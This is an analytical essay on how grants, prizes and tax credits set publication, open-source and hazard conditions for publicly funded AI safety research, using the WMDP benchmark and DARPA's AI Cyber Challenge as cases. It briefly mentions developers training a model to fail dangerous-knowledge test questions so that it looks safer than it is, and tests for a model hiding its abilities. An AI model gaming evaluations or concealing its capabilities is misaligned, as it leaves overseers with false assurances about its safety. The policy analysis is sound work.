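# Publication and Hazard Conditions on Publicly Funded AI Safety Research

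## What a public funder can require of safety research

AI safety research is technical work on making artificial intelligence systems reliable, secure and hard to misuse, rather than more powerful. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), which more than 100 people from 11 countries met to discuss, lists priorities for the field in three areas: assessing a system's risks, building the system to behave as intended, and monitoring it after release so that people can step in when something goes wrong. AI companies do much of this work themselves, but governments also fund some of it in universities, charities and firms. A government can require the researchers it funds to publish their papers and code, or to withhold a result.

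Safety research can produce methods, such as a way of training a model to refuse dangerous requests. It can produce measurement tools, including evaluations, which are procedures for finding out what a system can or will do, and test sets, which are fixed lists of questions with an answer key. It can also produce software, such as a program that monitors an AI system and raises an alarm, and findings about how a particular safeguard fails.

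### Why governments pay

The usual case for public money is that many companies can use the same research result without using it up. If one company finds a way to stop its chatbot from helping with cyberattacks, nine others can copy the method. Suppose the work costs £1 million and is worth £300,000 to each of the ten. Together they gain £3 million, but any one of them paying alone would lose £700,000, so unless it can charge the others it will probably not fund the work. Economists call the benefit to the others a spillover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 2025 analysis of insurance for advanced AI, applies this reasoning to exploratory safety research. It treats private underinvestment as a strong suspicion rather than a measured fact, and concludes that public grants remain essential.

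The market does not fall short everywhere, though. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a company that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses. Competition generally leads the businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profit. The company selling access may spend too little, because it has to bargain over fees and so recovers only part of what its safety work is worth to its customers. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, such as bad advice to a customer, but not catastrophes.

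A separate problem is that a company may lose little when its system injures people who are not its customers, as when someone uses an image generator to make intimate pictures of a person without consent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Publishing a safety method lets every company use it, but a company that does not bear the harm still has little reason to do so.

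Governments also want to use the results themselves. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), a government body that tests advanced models, opened a grant competition in 2024 for research on protecting society's institutions and infrastructure from the effects of AI. In its answers for applicants, *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), the institute asked for methods, tools and knowledge that it and its partners could use. That aim does not by itself require publication, since a government can use a tool that nobody else has seen.

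The sums are modest beside what companies spend on building AI, but they are growing. The British competition offered up to £200,000 a project, and the UK AI Safety Institute expected to make around 20 awards (*Systemic AI safety fast grants*, 2024). In the United States, *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists which research areas $10 million over two years would substantially improve, and recommended that Congress and federal agencies fund the most promising ones directly. In October 2026 the British government promised a further £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

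### When the state can attach a condition

Governments can deliver this money in three main ways, and the differences that matter here are mostly differences of timing.

A grant is public money paid for a described project under an agreement that can set conditions on its results. The two sides sign before the work begins, when the researcher needs the money and the funder can ask for a lot, but neither knows what the project will find. A funder who insists on publication may therefore force the release of something dangerous, and one who insists on secrecy may withhold something harmless. Funders can reduce this risk by leaving room to change the terms later and by staying in close contact with the project. The UK institute told applicants that its officers would be in regular contact, that grantees would have to present work in progress, and that a later round of funding would draw on the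 results of this one. A researcher who hopes for a second award has a reason to listen to the funder even on matters the agreement doesn't cover.

With a prize, the state pays only for meeting a published target, under rules that entrants accept in advance, and entrants fund their own work. If a prize were offered for the first program that catches 95% of a certain kind of attack on AI systems, the organiser could make release of the winning code a condition of payment, or could ask the winner to give it only to a government agency. Either way the organiser sees the result before paying, which a grant-maker does not. But an entrant who discovers something worth more than the prize can usually keep it and forgo the money, unless the rules bind everyone who enters and not only those who claim the prize. Britain's October 2026 package includes a prize of this general type, though not for safety.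 UA.News' *UK government announces £600 million to protect against AI threats* describes £15 million for AI-based solutions to problems of public policy, chiefly in health care.

A tax credit is a cut in a firm's tax bill in proportion to its qualifying research spending. The legislature writes down in a statute what counts as research, the firm does whatever work it likes, and afterwards it claims. Officials then check whether the spending meets the test. No one in government chose the project, and the test concerns the kind of work and its cost, so a firm that publishes a safety method normally receives the same credit as a firm that puts it in a drawer. Nothing stops a legislature from adding a condition on results. It would have to write one that suited every claimant, however, or create a separate credit for safety research and give tax inspectors the job of judging what is safe to publish,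 for which they have no training. (The "model-use credits" of up to £200 million that OpenAI and Anthropic offered to the British biological laboratory are something else: free use of the companies' models.)

### Openness, hazard, spillover and access

An openness condition requires funded researchers to make papers, data or code public. The British grants included one. Grantees kept the rights to their work but had to make every reasonable effort to share the knowledge they produced and to release any software under an open-source licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it.

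An information hazard is a risk of harm that arises from spreading true information. For example, if a researcher publishes a prompt that reliably gets a chatbot past its own refusals, the chatbot's maker needs that report, but it also helps anyone who wants to use the chatbot to commit a crime. Developers already use the term. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, notes that one company promised to publish its evaluations while minimising information hazards. The graders wanted more detail on how the company would decide what to cut, since without criteria set in advance the choice is left to its discretion. A public funder who writes "unless hazardous" into a grant agreement without such criteria also leaves the choice to someone's discretion.

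A capability spillover is a safety result that also makes AI systems more powerful or quicker to build. It can differ from the economists' spillover above because the funder may not have wanted to create the value that escapes. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers developed it in part to make models do what people intend, and Tsoy lists it among the ways to make a model avoid toxic language or refuse to assist with misconduct. It also made chatbots far more useful, and so easier to sell. Whether its overall effect on safety was negative is disputed.

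Controlled access means sharing results only with approved people, for approved uses, under enforceable rules. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes how outside testers could examine a model's protective filters in a monitored setting for a limited time. They would see only what their task needs, and the company would keep a record of what they do. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for research papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Where public release would create a material risk, a confidential panel would inspect the evidence and the authors would publish a summary. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) applies controlled access to AI tools for biology, with stricter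 checks on users of riskier tools. One of NTI's reasons is that knowing who the users are provides a basis for overseeing what they do.

### One test set, three effects

One release can fall under several of these terms at once, so a funder cannot simply use them to sort projects into safe and dangerous ones.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presented 4,157 multiple-choice questions that test for dangerous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, 1,520 of them on biology. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The questions cover knowledge that precedes, is closely related to or forms part of knowing how to make a weapon, but they do not ask how to make one. The theory is that a model without any of this knowledge will be of little use to a would-be attacker. Writing the questions cost over $200,000, roughly the size of one of the British grants,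 so a public funder could easily have faced the same decision about what to release.

Li and colleagues published their questions because AI companies were checking their own models for dangerous knowledge with private tests, which left outside researchers with nothing to use. They also tested the first defence on the public questions. They altered a small open model, Zephyr-7B, so that its internal activity on hazardous text moved towards that of a novice while its activity on ordinary text stayed the same. Its score on the biology questions dropped from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would give 25%. It lost only a point and a half on a broad test of academic knowledge, though it did lose much of its introductory virology. The protection was also fragile, since further training restored the lost knowledge in a similar experiment on the cybersecurity questions. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a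 study of removing hazardous material from the text a model learns from, relies on the biology questions and describes them as widely used for measuring safeguards. In November 2026, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used all 408 chemistry questions, with the caution that they do not test whether a model would actually help someone through a task of many steps.

The questions might also help people with malicious aims, because a list of what experts consider worth testing also shows what is worth learning. Li and colleagues conceded in a risk questionnaire attached to their paper that the test "may inadvertently serve as a roadmap for malicious use". Experts flagged sensitive questions, two further experts checked each question in biology and chemistry, and lawyers reviewed the whole set against American export controls. This process removed 122 biology questions. Li and colleagues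 judged that the remaining questions would add little to what a low-skilled person could find online. That judgement is informed and probably good, but it is not a measurement, and publication is hard to reverse if it turns out to be wrong. The set has since become smaller (*ICCU* (2026) counts 3,668 questions, 1,273 of them on biology), but trimming a public file does not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

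Publishing a test also makes it less reliable. Developers train language models on text from across the web, which can include published questions and their answers. A model may then score well because it has already seen the questions. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies which found no method that reliably detects this contamination in all circumstances, so a high score always leaves some doubt. Li and colleagues noted that the problem had begun before they released anything, since many of their biology questions came from open-access papers that had probably been in models' training data.

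In a test of dangerous knowledge, a score that is too low is more worrying than one that is too high. A developer who can see the questions can train a model to fail only those questions while keeping the surrounding knowledge, so the model looks safer than it is. *The Singapore Consensus* gives this sort of gaming as a reason to keep evaluation materials secure and maintain them over time. The original argument for public funding, that research results stay useful, therefore holds only partly for test sets, because somebody has to keep writing new ones. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues for paying for that work from public funds, as governments already do for measurement standards.

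Li and colleagues held back 122 questions. Models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after the treatment that removed hazardous knowledge, which is some evidence that the public questions measure what they should. Keeping them private limited the hazard and preserved a check unspoiled by publication, but outsiders cannot repeat it.

A grant-maker could have asked for that division in the agreement, and a prize organiser could have put it in the rules. Under a tax credit, the firm would have kept the decision, which is sometimes acceptable. *The Singapore Consensus* lists results, such as risk thresholds and certain evaluations, that developers may find it in their own interest to share. Where they would share them anyway, a publication condition adds nothing. A public funder therefore has to decide when to require publication, when to require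 restriction, and when to require neither.

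## What grant, prize and tax-credit documents say about results

Funders mostly set the conditions on results before the research begins, in standard terms that cover a whole programme. These terms vary considerably, even between two British schemes that the same institute opened in consecutive years.

### Two British grant schemes

The UK AI Safety Institute set the openness condition for its 2024 Systemic AI Safety Grants in one sentence of its answers to applicants. It asked grant recipients to make every reasonable effort to share findings and release software "unless otherwise agreed in writing with UKRI". UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) distributes most of Britain's public research money, and two of its branches handled the reviewing and paperwork for the grants.

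This exception is the only stated way for a grantee to get permission to withhold a dangerous result, and the institute gave no criteria for it. The decision was left to UKRI, which administers the grants, so a grantee would need a letter from UKRI. The institute chose which projects to fund and employs people who test AI systems for dangerous abilities, but the answers did not require UKRI to ask for its advice, though UKRI could do so.

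This problem could realistically have arisen in this programme, because the call invited studies of how society's systems, including critical national infrastructure, are vulnerable to advanced AI over the next two to five years. A good study might show how someone could disrupt an electricity network, and the grantees would by default have had to publish it. They might have argued that publishing was not a "reasonable" effort. A lawyer could read the same qualifier as covering software too, in which case grantees had to try to release their code but did not strictly have to succeed. The institute set no deadline and named no licence or archive, so it would have been hard to show that a slow grantee had broken the terms.

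University grantees had a firmer duty under UKRI's rules. UKRI paid lead organisations under its standard terms, and its open access policy, in force since April 2022, requires authors to make peer-reviewed research articles free to read as soon as they are published.

The institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), opened the Alignment Project in July 2025. The project funds research on stopping AI systems from taking harmful actions and on designing systems that do not attempt them. It began with £15 million from a coalition of funders, some of which offered venture capital instead of grants, and it advertised awards of £50,000 to £1 million. AISI's parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), published a model agreement for the projects it funds itself. The other funders may use their own agreements.

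DSIT's agreement has 30 clauses and six annexes. None of the standard terms requires publishing a paper or releasing code, but three clauses are related closely enough to need explaining.

Under clause 17, the recipient owns the results but gives the state an irrevocable, worldwide, royalty-free licence to use them "for the purpose of supporting other projects". DSIT defined "use" to include publishing the material, selling it and sublicensing it to anyone. The government can therefore publish a grantee's code against the grantee's wishes if it has a copy and can connect the publication to another project. It may not have a copy, because no clause requires recipients to hand over code as such. DSIT also defined the licensed material as everything the recipient produces during the funding period, not only the funded work. Read literally, this means a university that accepted £50,000 would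 license its entire output for that period. DSIT presumably did not intend this, and a separate definition of unrelated work suggests a narrower licence.

Clause 12, on confidentiality, and clause 17, on ownership of results, together leave grantees free to publish their own findings. DSIT's definition of confidential information includes anything the parties develop during the project, but the recipient's duty under clause 12 covers only confidential information "belonging to the Authority", meaning DSIT, and under clause 17 the results belong to the recipient. Grantees therefore need permission only for what the government contributed. Separating the government's contributions from the grantee's may be hard in practice, since AISI assigns each project a research sponsor who advises on the work. DSIT can pass a recipient's confidential information to other departments and to contractors,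 and it decides whether freedom-of-information law requires disclosure.

Clause 22, headed "Publicity", requires recipients to acknowledge the government's support and display its logo, but not to submit papers for approval. Under clause 5.3, a research grant can cover the cost of publishing results, but DSIT does not require publication.

An individual project could still carry an openness condition. DSIT left the annexes for the project description and the performance measures blank, and it could write "release the tool" into either. A recipient who made too little progress towards the release would then be in default. The published model is also a working draft that refers to a non-existent "paragraph 0" and still has a drafter's query in the margin of the default clause, so the agreements that grantees signed may differ from it.

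DSIT has no express power to stop publication, though it has indirect ones. It can change the funded activities on reasonable written notice, reduce the grant after a review, or end the agreement on 30 working days' notice without giving a reason. It normally pays monthly in arrears, so a laboratory that ignored a request to hold something back might not recover salaries it had already paid. This pressure fades just when a paper is likely to appear. The agreement lasts only for the funding period, apart from a few terms such as audit rights, and researchers often finish writing after the money has run out. DSIT can reclaim past payments only after a default, and ordinary publication is not one. (Bringing the department into disrepute is, but only during the funding period.)

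In AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), applicants asked twice whether funders would have to approve publications. AISI replied that any restrictions would vary case by case with the funding source and type of project, and told applicants to clarify the requirements with the funder "before disseminating results". It mentioned commercial or sensitive information only for projects backed by venture capital.

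Deciding case by case is defensible, since AISI was accepting proposals on new threats as well as on defences, but AISI published no criteria for the decisions and named no one to make them. DSIT's own grants also have no clause to enforce such decisions, and the answers are not part of the grant agreement. A DSIT grantee who published without asking would probably be within its rights, though it might hurt its chances of a second grant. AISI also said that the terms were typically not negotiable, so a university that wanted written confirmation of its freedom to publish might not have got it.

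The British government said in February 2026 that OpenAI and Microsoft had joined the coalition, that the fund had grown to £27 million and that the first round had paid for about 60 projects. AISI recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months, so many of them will still be running.

### A prize that required release

The most exact openness condition in any of these documents is in section 3.4 of the *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the American military's research agency, ran this prize competition from 2023 to 2025. Teams built "cyber reasoning systems", programs that find and repair security flaws in software without human help.

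Under that section, a team had to agree to release its system as open-source software before it could accept a semi-final prize, compete in the final or accept a final prize. The licence had to be approved by the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that keeps a widely used list of such licences. Finalists had to release both their semi-final and final systems within two weeks of the final. A team that refused faced disqualification, and DARPA reserved the right to publish the system itself. Before competing in the final, teams had to give DARPA a detailed release plan and all the source code and other material needed to build and run their systems, which meant it could publish them without the team's help. British grantees only had to make an effort to publish, whereas DARPA had a set date on which it could publish the code itself.

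The release condition applied only to the seven semi-final prizes of $2 million each and the three final prizes, which together made up $22.5 million of the $29.5 million on offer. DARPA also awarded up to seven small businesses $1 million each at the start, based on written proposals, and they could keep this money without releasing anything. Their open-source plans counted for 10% of the proposal score. A team that considered its system too valuable or too dangerous to release could have declined the $2 million.

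DARPA also exempted intellectual property that existed before the competition began in March 2024, and outside commercial products that a system relied on. Both exemptions are sensible, since few firms would enter a contest if it meant losing their existing business, but they limit what the public gets. Many of the systems could use commercial language models, so anyone who downloads such a system may still have to pay an AI company to run it as its makers intended.

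DARPA issued the first contest rules on 9 August 2023, revised the open-source requirement on 26 October and 13 December, and included section 3.4 among the changes of 29 March 2024. Its change table lists the dates and sections but not the old wording. In December, DARPA also replaced a track that had used federal small-business research funding with the $1 million prizes, so the same firms moved from one kind of public money to another (DARPA, 2023).

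DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) required teams that had trained their own AI models to release the models' design and weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its behaviour). Teams had to show their training data to the organisers but could keep it from the public. The 2024 rules had already covered models, so the guide mostly spelled out an existing duty. DARPA issued that version on 6 June 2025, twenty days before the scored round opened, which left entrants little time to object. They had in any case accepted terms that DARPA could revise at any time by posting a new version.

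DARPA wrote no exception for hazardous code, although a program that finds flaws for defenders may also find them for attackers. Its one secrecy term barred teams from sharing data from a round until DARPA had announced the final results, to keep the contest fair. DARPA treated individual flaws differently from the tools that found them. When a semi-final system discovered a real bug in SQLite, a widely used database program, the bug was reported to SQLite's developers under their own guidelines (DARPA, 2024).

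According to DARPA, all seven finalists released their systems as required, four on the day of the results and the other three later. The official AIxCC archive links to the systems and offers the contest's test problems and infrastructure. *SoK* (2026), written partly by members of the winning team, draws on the source code and other records to analyse why some systems performed better than others. The researchers also talked to the organisers and every finalist team, so the paper is weak evidence of how much an outsider could learn from the released code alone.

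It is important to put such a condition in the rules because the statute DARPA relied on, 15 U.S.C. § 3719, bars the federal government from taking an interest in an entrant's intellectual property without the entrant's written consent. An agency that did not get consent beforehand would have to negotiate with the winner afterwards.

### Rules for every grantee

Much safety research is funded without programme-specific terms. In the United States, a university group with an ordinary federal grant comes under the general rules on ownership. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities keep patents on inventions they make with federal money. The federal grant regulations (2 CFR 200.315) also let them hold copyright in the work they produce, while the government keeps a licence to reproduce, publish and use it for federal purposes. This arrangement is similar to the one in clause 17 of the DSIT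 agreement.

The main document on publication is an August 2022 memorandum from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, *Ensuring Free, Immediate, and Equitable Access to Federally Funded Research*. It instructed agencies to make peer-reviewed papers from federally funded work, and the data behind them, free to the public without delay, and gave them until the end of 2025 to comply. Agencies could previously let publishers charge for access during the first twelve months. The memorandum allowed limits on sharing data, including for legal, privacy and security reasons.

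The National Institutes of Health (NIH) applies the rule to manuscripts that a journal accepted on or after 1 July 2025, a start date it moved forward from the end of that year. Authors must deposit the manuscript in PubMed Central, a public archive, on acceptance, and the archive releases it on the day of publication. The National Science Foundation (NSF) matters more for AI safety because it funds a large part of American academic computer science and in 2023 opened a programme on the safety of machine-learning systems. NSF committed to the same immediate access in its public access plan of February 2023. Its policy also covers papers in refereed conference proceedings, where computer scientists publish much of their work.

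These duties apply only once there is a paper. A researcher who finds that a safeguard fails but never writes it up does not have to tell the public, beyond what goes into progress reports to the agency. The duties also do little to make code available. NSF expects grantees to share their data with other researchers within a reasonable time but only encourages them to share software. That is a large gap for a field whose most useful results are often tools and test sets, and the British and DARPA terms both went further.

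American agencies mostly leave restrictions on publication to the classification system, the formal procedure for making information secret. Under NSDD-189, a presidential directive of 1985, the government should not otherwise restrict the publication of federally funded fundamental research, except where a statute provides for it. NSF grantees who believe that their results require classification must send the material to an agency with the relevant expertise, protect it in the meantime and inform their NSF programme officer, so the procedure depends on the researcher noticing the danger first. Classification is for matters of national security, so it would fit a method for attacking military networks better than a prompt that gets a chatbot past its refusals.

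Defence contracts are stricter. Under a standard clause, DFARS 252.204-7000, a contractor needs written approval before releasing even unclassified information about the work, unless the information is already public or the contracting officer has determined in writing that the project is fundamental research. This is prepublication review, and the parties settle before the work begins whether it applies.

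Under the European Commission's model grant agreement for Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme for 2021 to 2027, recipients own their results (Article 16). Article 17 and its annex require recipients to disseminate their results as soon as feasible, subject to intellectual property protection, security rules and the recipients' legitimate interests. This duty is wider than the American one because it covers results in general. The terms for scientific papers are stricter. Authors must deposit a copy in a trusted archive by the time of publication and make it freely available immediately under an open licence.

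Data must be "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". A recipient who keeps data closed must justify the decision in the project's data management plan. This modest requirement gives officials a written reason to read, which neither British scheme does. Authors must also describe the software and other tools needed to check a paper's conclusions, but they normally need not release them. Before circulating results, a partner must by default give the other partners 15 days' notice, and they can object if publication would significantly harm their legitimate interests. A partner worried about harm to people outside the project could not easily use this right.

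To address that worry, the Commission can subject a sensitive proposal to security scrutiny before signing the grant agreement. It can then limit who sees particular outputs, have them classified, or decline to fund the work. Article 13 of the agreement covers how recipients must handle such material, and a recipient who breaks the openness or security terms can lose part of the grant. Like the American defence clause, though, the scrutiny happens before there are any results, so a project that seemed harmless when proposed will probably have no special limits if it turns out to be hazardous.

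### What a tax credit asks for

The American research tax credit, in section 41 of the Internal Revenue Code, has none of these terms. To qualify, the work must be technological in nature, rely on a process of experimentation, and aim at a new or improved product or process, including one that is more reliable. An AI company's work on making its model refuse dangerous requests could well qualify.

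Under the simplified method, the credit is 14% of the amount by which this year's qualifying spending exceeds half the average of the previous three years. The formula does not depend on what happens to the results. A company that averaged $10 million a year and spends $12 million this year exceeds half its average by $7 million, so its credit is $980,000 before adjustments elsewhere in the tax code.

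Some safety research does not qualify for the credit, because Congress excluded research done after commercial production of the product has begun, routine quality-control testing, and research in the social sciences. Checking a model that is already on sale could fall under either of the first two exclusions, depending on how novel the checking is. *The Singapore Consensus* treats monitoring after release as one of the field's three areas, so the credit may not cover much of the work a safety programme would want to support.

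Congress also excluded research from the credit "to the extent funded" by someone else's grant or contract. Under the Treasury's regulations, a firm that keeps substantial rights in its results must subtract what it was paid for doing the research. If it receives a $1 million grant towards a $1.5 million project, it can count at most $500,000 towards the credit. Payments that depend on success do not count as funding, so a firm could probably claim the credit for work that later wins a prize. The public would then pay for the same work through both the credit and the prize, but only the prize money would carry an openness condition.

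Outsiders also cannot find out who is claiming the credit, because section 6103 of the code makes tax returns and the information in them confidential. An official who wilfully discloses them commits a felony. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) now asks larger claimants for details of each product on its revised claim form, but those answers are confidential too. An AI company's accounts, if it publishes any, might give a total for the credit, but they would not describe the projects, so the public could not tell whether the company had used the credit for safety research.

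Australia has lifted part of this secrecy. For tax years starting from July 2021, its tax commissioner publishes the name of each company that claims the R&D Tax Incentive and the amount of research spending it claimed, after about two years. The list can help journalists and legislators ask whether the money is well spent, but it does not describe the research, so Australian firms are as free as American ones to leave their findings unpublished.

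American tax law already sets a condition on research results for charities. Under Treasury regulations (26 CFR 1.501(c)(3)-1), a tax-exempt scientific organisation can show that its research serves the public interest by making the results available to the public on a non-discriminatory basis. Because this condition concerns the organisation's whole purpose, it is easier to apply than a rule about each of a large company's projects.

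To make a tax credit conditional on publication, the statute would have to set a deadline and define the required output: a paper, a working copy of the code, or a test set with its answers. Firms claim credits every year, but results may take three years, so the legislature would have to either delay the credit until the firm deposited the output or grant it at once and take it back if nothing appeared. Congress already takes back investment credits when a firm sells the property too early. The statute would also need an exemption for information hazards that allowed a confidential deposit in place of publication. Otherwise, a firm that found something dangerous would have to choose between publishing it and losing the credit. In the United States, Congress would also have to amend section 6103 of the tax code to let the IRS share the claim with whoever checks the output and to let the public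 learn which firms had received the credit.

Agencies other than the tax authority can do the checking. For the credit on restoring historic buildings, the National Park Service certifies the restoration and the IRS handles the tax. For the section 48C credit on energy manufacturing projects, the Department of Energy assessed the applications, and the Treasury had to publish the names of successful applicants and the amounts. In Australia, a government board called Industry Innovation and Science Australia registers research for the country's research incentive and can rule on whether it qualifies. The board's findings bind the tax commissioner.

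A safety credit could follow the same pattern, with a technical agency such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology confirming that the firm had deposited what it promised. That check would be simple, but judging whether a firm is honest when it claims a result is too hazardous to publish would take specialists and access to the result. The agency would then be doing most of a grant-maker's work on a project it had not chosen.

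### The terms compared

The table gives the standard terms. Individual agreements can depart from them, and export-control and secrecy laws apply whatever the funder has written.

| Instrument | Who owns results | Duty to publish | Duty to release code | Power to restrict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Systemic AI Safety Grants (2024) | Recipient | Every reasonable effort | Yes, under an open-source licence, perhaps to the same standard of effort | UKRI can waive the duties in writing; no stated power to forbid release |
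| UK Alignment Project, DSIT agreement (2025) | Recipient, with a broad licence to the state | None | None | No express power; DSIT can change, cut or end the grant. AISI describes restrictions across the coalition as case by case |
| DARPA AI Cyber Challenge (2023–2025) | Team | None for papers; technical report to DARPA | Yes, within two weeks of the final, including model weights | Temporary ban on sharing data from each round |
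| NIH grants | Recipient, with a federal licence | Free access to accepted papers on publication | No general duty | Mainly classification |
| NSF grants | Recipient, with a federal licence | Free access to papers, immediate under the 2023 plan | Encouragement only | Mainly classification; grantees must report results that may need it |
| Horizon Europe grants | Recipient | Yes, as soon as feasible; papers free at once | No general duty; authors describe the tools needed to check a paper | Security scrutiny before signing; limits on particular outputs |
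| US research credit (section 41) | Firm | None | None | None |
| Australian R&D Tax Incentive | Firm | None; the tax office publishes names and spending | None | None |

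## Economic and hazard arguments for and against required disclosure

There are good arguments both for requiring publication and for permitting secrecy. Economists have held for decades that knowledge should be free to use once someone has paid to produce it. Philosophers and security researchers have described how true and useful findings can also make harm easier. Each argument holds for some results, so a funder needs a way to tell which one applies to a given result.

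### The economic case for openness

In the classic account, *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the American economist Kenneth Arrow argued that information, once it exists, should be free apart from the cost of passing it on. For example, sending a method for catching deceptive behaviour in an AI system to a second laboratory costs almost nothing, and charging more than that would shut out some laboratories that would benefit from it. Companies would have little reason to do research if they had to give away the results, so Arrow wanted government, or another body that does not depend on profits, to pay for it.

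He also noticed that a buyer cannot judge what a finding is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have no need to pay for it. A laboratory that wanted to license its safety method to a rival would face this problem, so trade between companies is a poor substitute for publication.

The usual objection to free access is that it takes away the inventor's reward. That objection is weak when the taxpayer has covered the full cost of the work. A funder who lets the grantee keep the results private in that case has paid for the research but not for publication, which costs far less. The objection is stronger when a firm puts up half the money, and stronger still for a 14% tax credit, where the firm bears most of the cost. Arrow's reasoning therefore supports a strong duty to publish on a full-cost grant and a much lighter one on a small subsidy.

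Another argument for required disclosure is that it reduces duplicated work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists large upfront costs, alongside spillovers, among the reasons AI companies do too little safety research. A test for whether a model is hiding its abilities costs about the same to develop whether one laboratory uses it or ten. If it costs £1 million and ten laboratories each develop their own in secret, they spend £10 million in total, when one could have built it and let the others download it. Secrecy also hides failures, so one laboratory may spend a year on an approach that another has already found useless.

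Some of that repetition is useful, though. Two teams that build the same test separately may notice different flaws, and if they get the same answer, outsiders have more reason to believe it. If results are published, a laboratory can still repeat the work, but can do so deliberately rather than unknowingly.

The remaining economic argument for disclosure is that it lets outsiders check a company's claims. A company that reports that its safeguard blocks 99% of dangerous requests benefits if people believe it, and outsiders can test the claim only if they have the safeguard or a good description of it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2019), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, count accountability and scientific progress among the benefits of openness, separately from any effect on security. Publication can also show that the work was done. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development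 Deadlines*, describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of advanced AI, that would require a laboratory to devote a minimum share of its computing power to published safety research, 25% in the group's example. A regulator would struggle to enforce such a minimum on unpublished work, because a laboratory could call almost anything safety research.

A few competent people with no stake in the answer would be enough to check a result, however, if others trust how they were chosen. So this argument supports giving checkers access in every case, but supports public release only when there is no reason to withhold the result. Arrow's argument also has a gap, because he assumed that each additional user of a finding gains from it and harms nobody, whereas some users could be planning a cyberattack.

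### How a true finding can do harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogues the ways true information can hurt people. Its definition covers potential as well as actual spread, so a dangerous result that is kept secret is already a small hazard, because someone may steal it. Several of Bostrom's types fit safety research well, and they call for different precautions.

A data hazard in safety research comes from specific details, such as a list of prompts that get past a chatbot's refusals or the 122 biology questions that Li and colleagues removed from their public test. A funder can often deal with this hazard by asking the researcher to publish the paper without those details.

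An idea hazard exists even without the details, because a general idea may be all that a well-prepared person needs. Bostrom's example is the idea of using fission to make a bomb, and he adds that merely showing something to be possible can encourage others to try it. Li and colleagues' finding that further training restores the knowledge they had removed from a model is a modest case, because anyone who reads it knows what to attempt, even without the code. Leaving out the code therefore does little against an idea hazard, and a funder worried about one has to consider the paper itself.

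An attention hazard can arise even when every fact is already public. Someone who wants to do damage has many options and may not know which are promising, and a careful study of a country's weakest points shows them where to look. The British call for research on how critical infrastructure is vulnerable to AI invited work of this sort. The fact that the information is already available online does not fully remove the hazard, because the list of weak points is new.

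Bostrom also warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, since an adversary may infer that the secret is worth having. *Spycatcher*, the memoir of former British intelligence officer Peter Wright, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A funder who orders a grantee to withdraw a paper the grantee has already announced runs the same risk. Routine review before anyone outside the project knows about the result would attract less notice, which is a reason to write the review into the agreement at the start.

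Disclosure can also make people less frank. When the committee that sets American interest rates began to publish detailed transcripts of its meetings, members voiced less dissent and the quality of debate seemed to fall, according to a study that Bostrom cites. Safety researchers might likewise write blander notes about a failed safeguard if they expected the notes to become public. This supports applying openness conditions to finished papers, code and data, but not to working records.

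Bostrom acknowledges that his catalogue of information hazards does not estimate how common or serious the harms are, or weigh them against the benefits of information. Nearly every finding fits one of his types. Even medical advances that reduce infant mortality count as hazardous, because they could contribute to overpopulation. If a grant agreement let researchers withhold any result that posed an "information hazard" in this sense, they could withhold almost any result. The definition does not include the criteria such an exception needs for deciding which results researchers may withhold.

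### Capability spillover and the order of discovery

Bostrom uses the term "development hazard" for progress that produces new abilities with bad consequences, regardless of who is competing at the time. Capability spillover is a hazard of this kind. A safety paper can lead to harm even if no criminal reads it, because laboratories that adopt its method may build powerful systems sooner.

Bostrom makes a related point about weapons research. If a leading country can keep only its newest generation of weapons secret, inventing new generations faster leaves its lead over a rival unchanged, and both countries reach more destructive weapons sooner. Publishing a dual-purpose AI method could similarly leave laboratories in the same order while giving everyone less time to prepare.

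How much that lost time matters depends on how people would have used it. Gan, an economist, models a laboratory that divides its computing power between customers, more capable systems and safety research. In his model, extra time reduces danger only through safety research. In his main scenario, a laboratory that put all its computing power into safety could halve the danger from a given system every 2.9 months. A spillover that brought later systems forward by three months would therefore prevent at most about one halving, and less if the laboratory used 5% of its computing power for safety, as it normally does in the scenario. Gan took the scenario's numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgements, since no one has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

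A funder can also try to influence which discoveries come first. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) propose delaying technologies that increase a risk and speeding up those that reduce it by defending against the danger, making a risky technology safer or replacing it. They model this on climate policy, in which governments have sped up low-emission technology. Bostrom had already set out the idea in *Superintelligence*, as Sandbrink and colleagues acknowledged when they introduced their paper.

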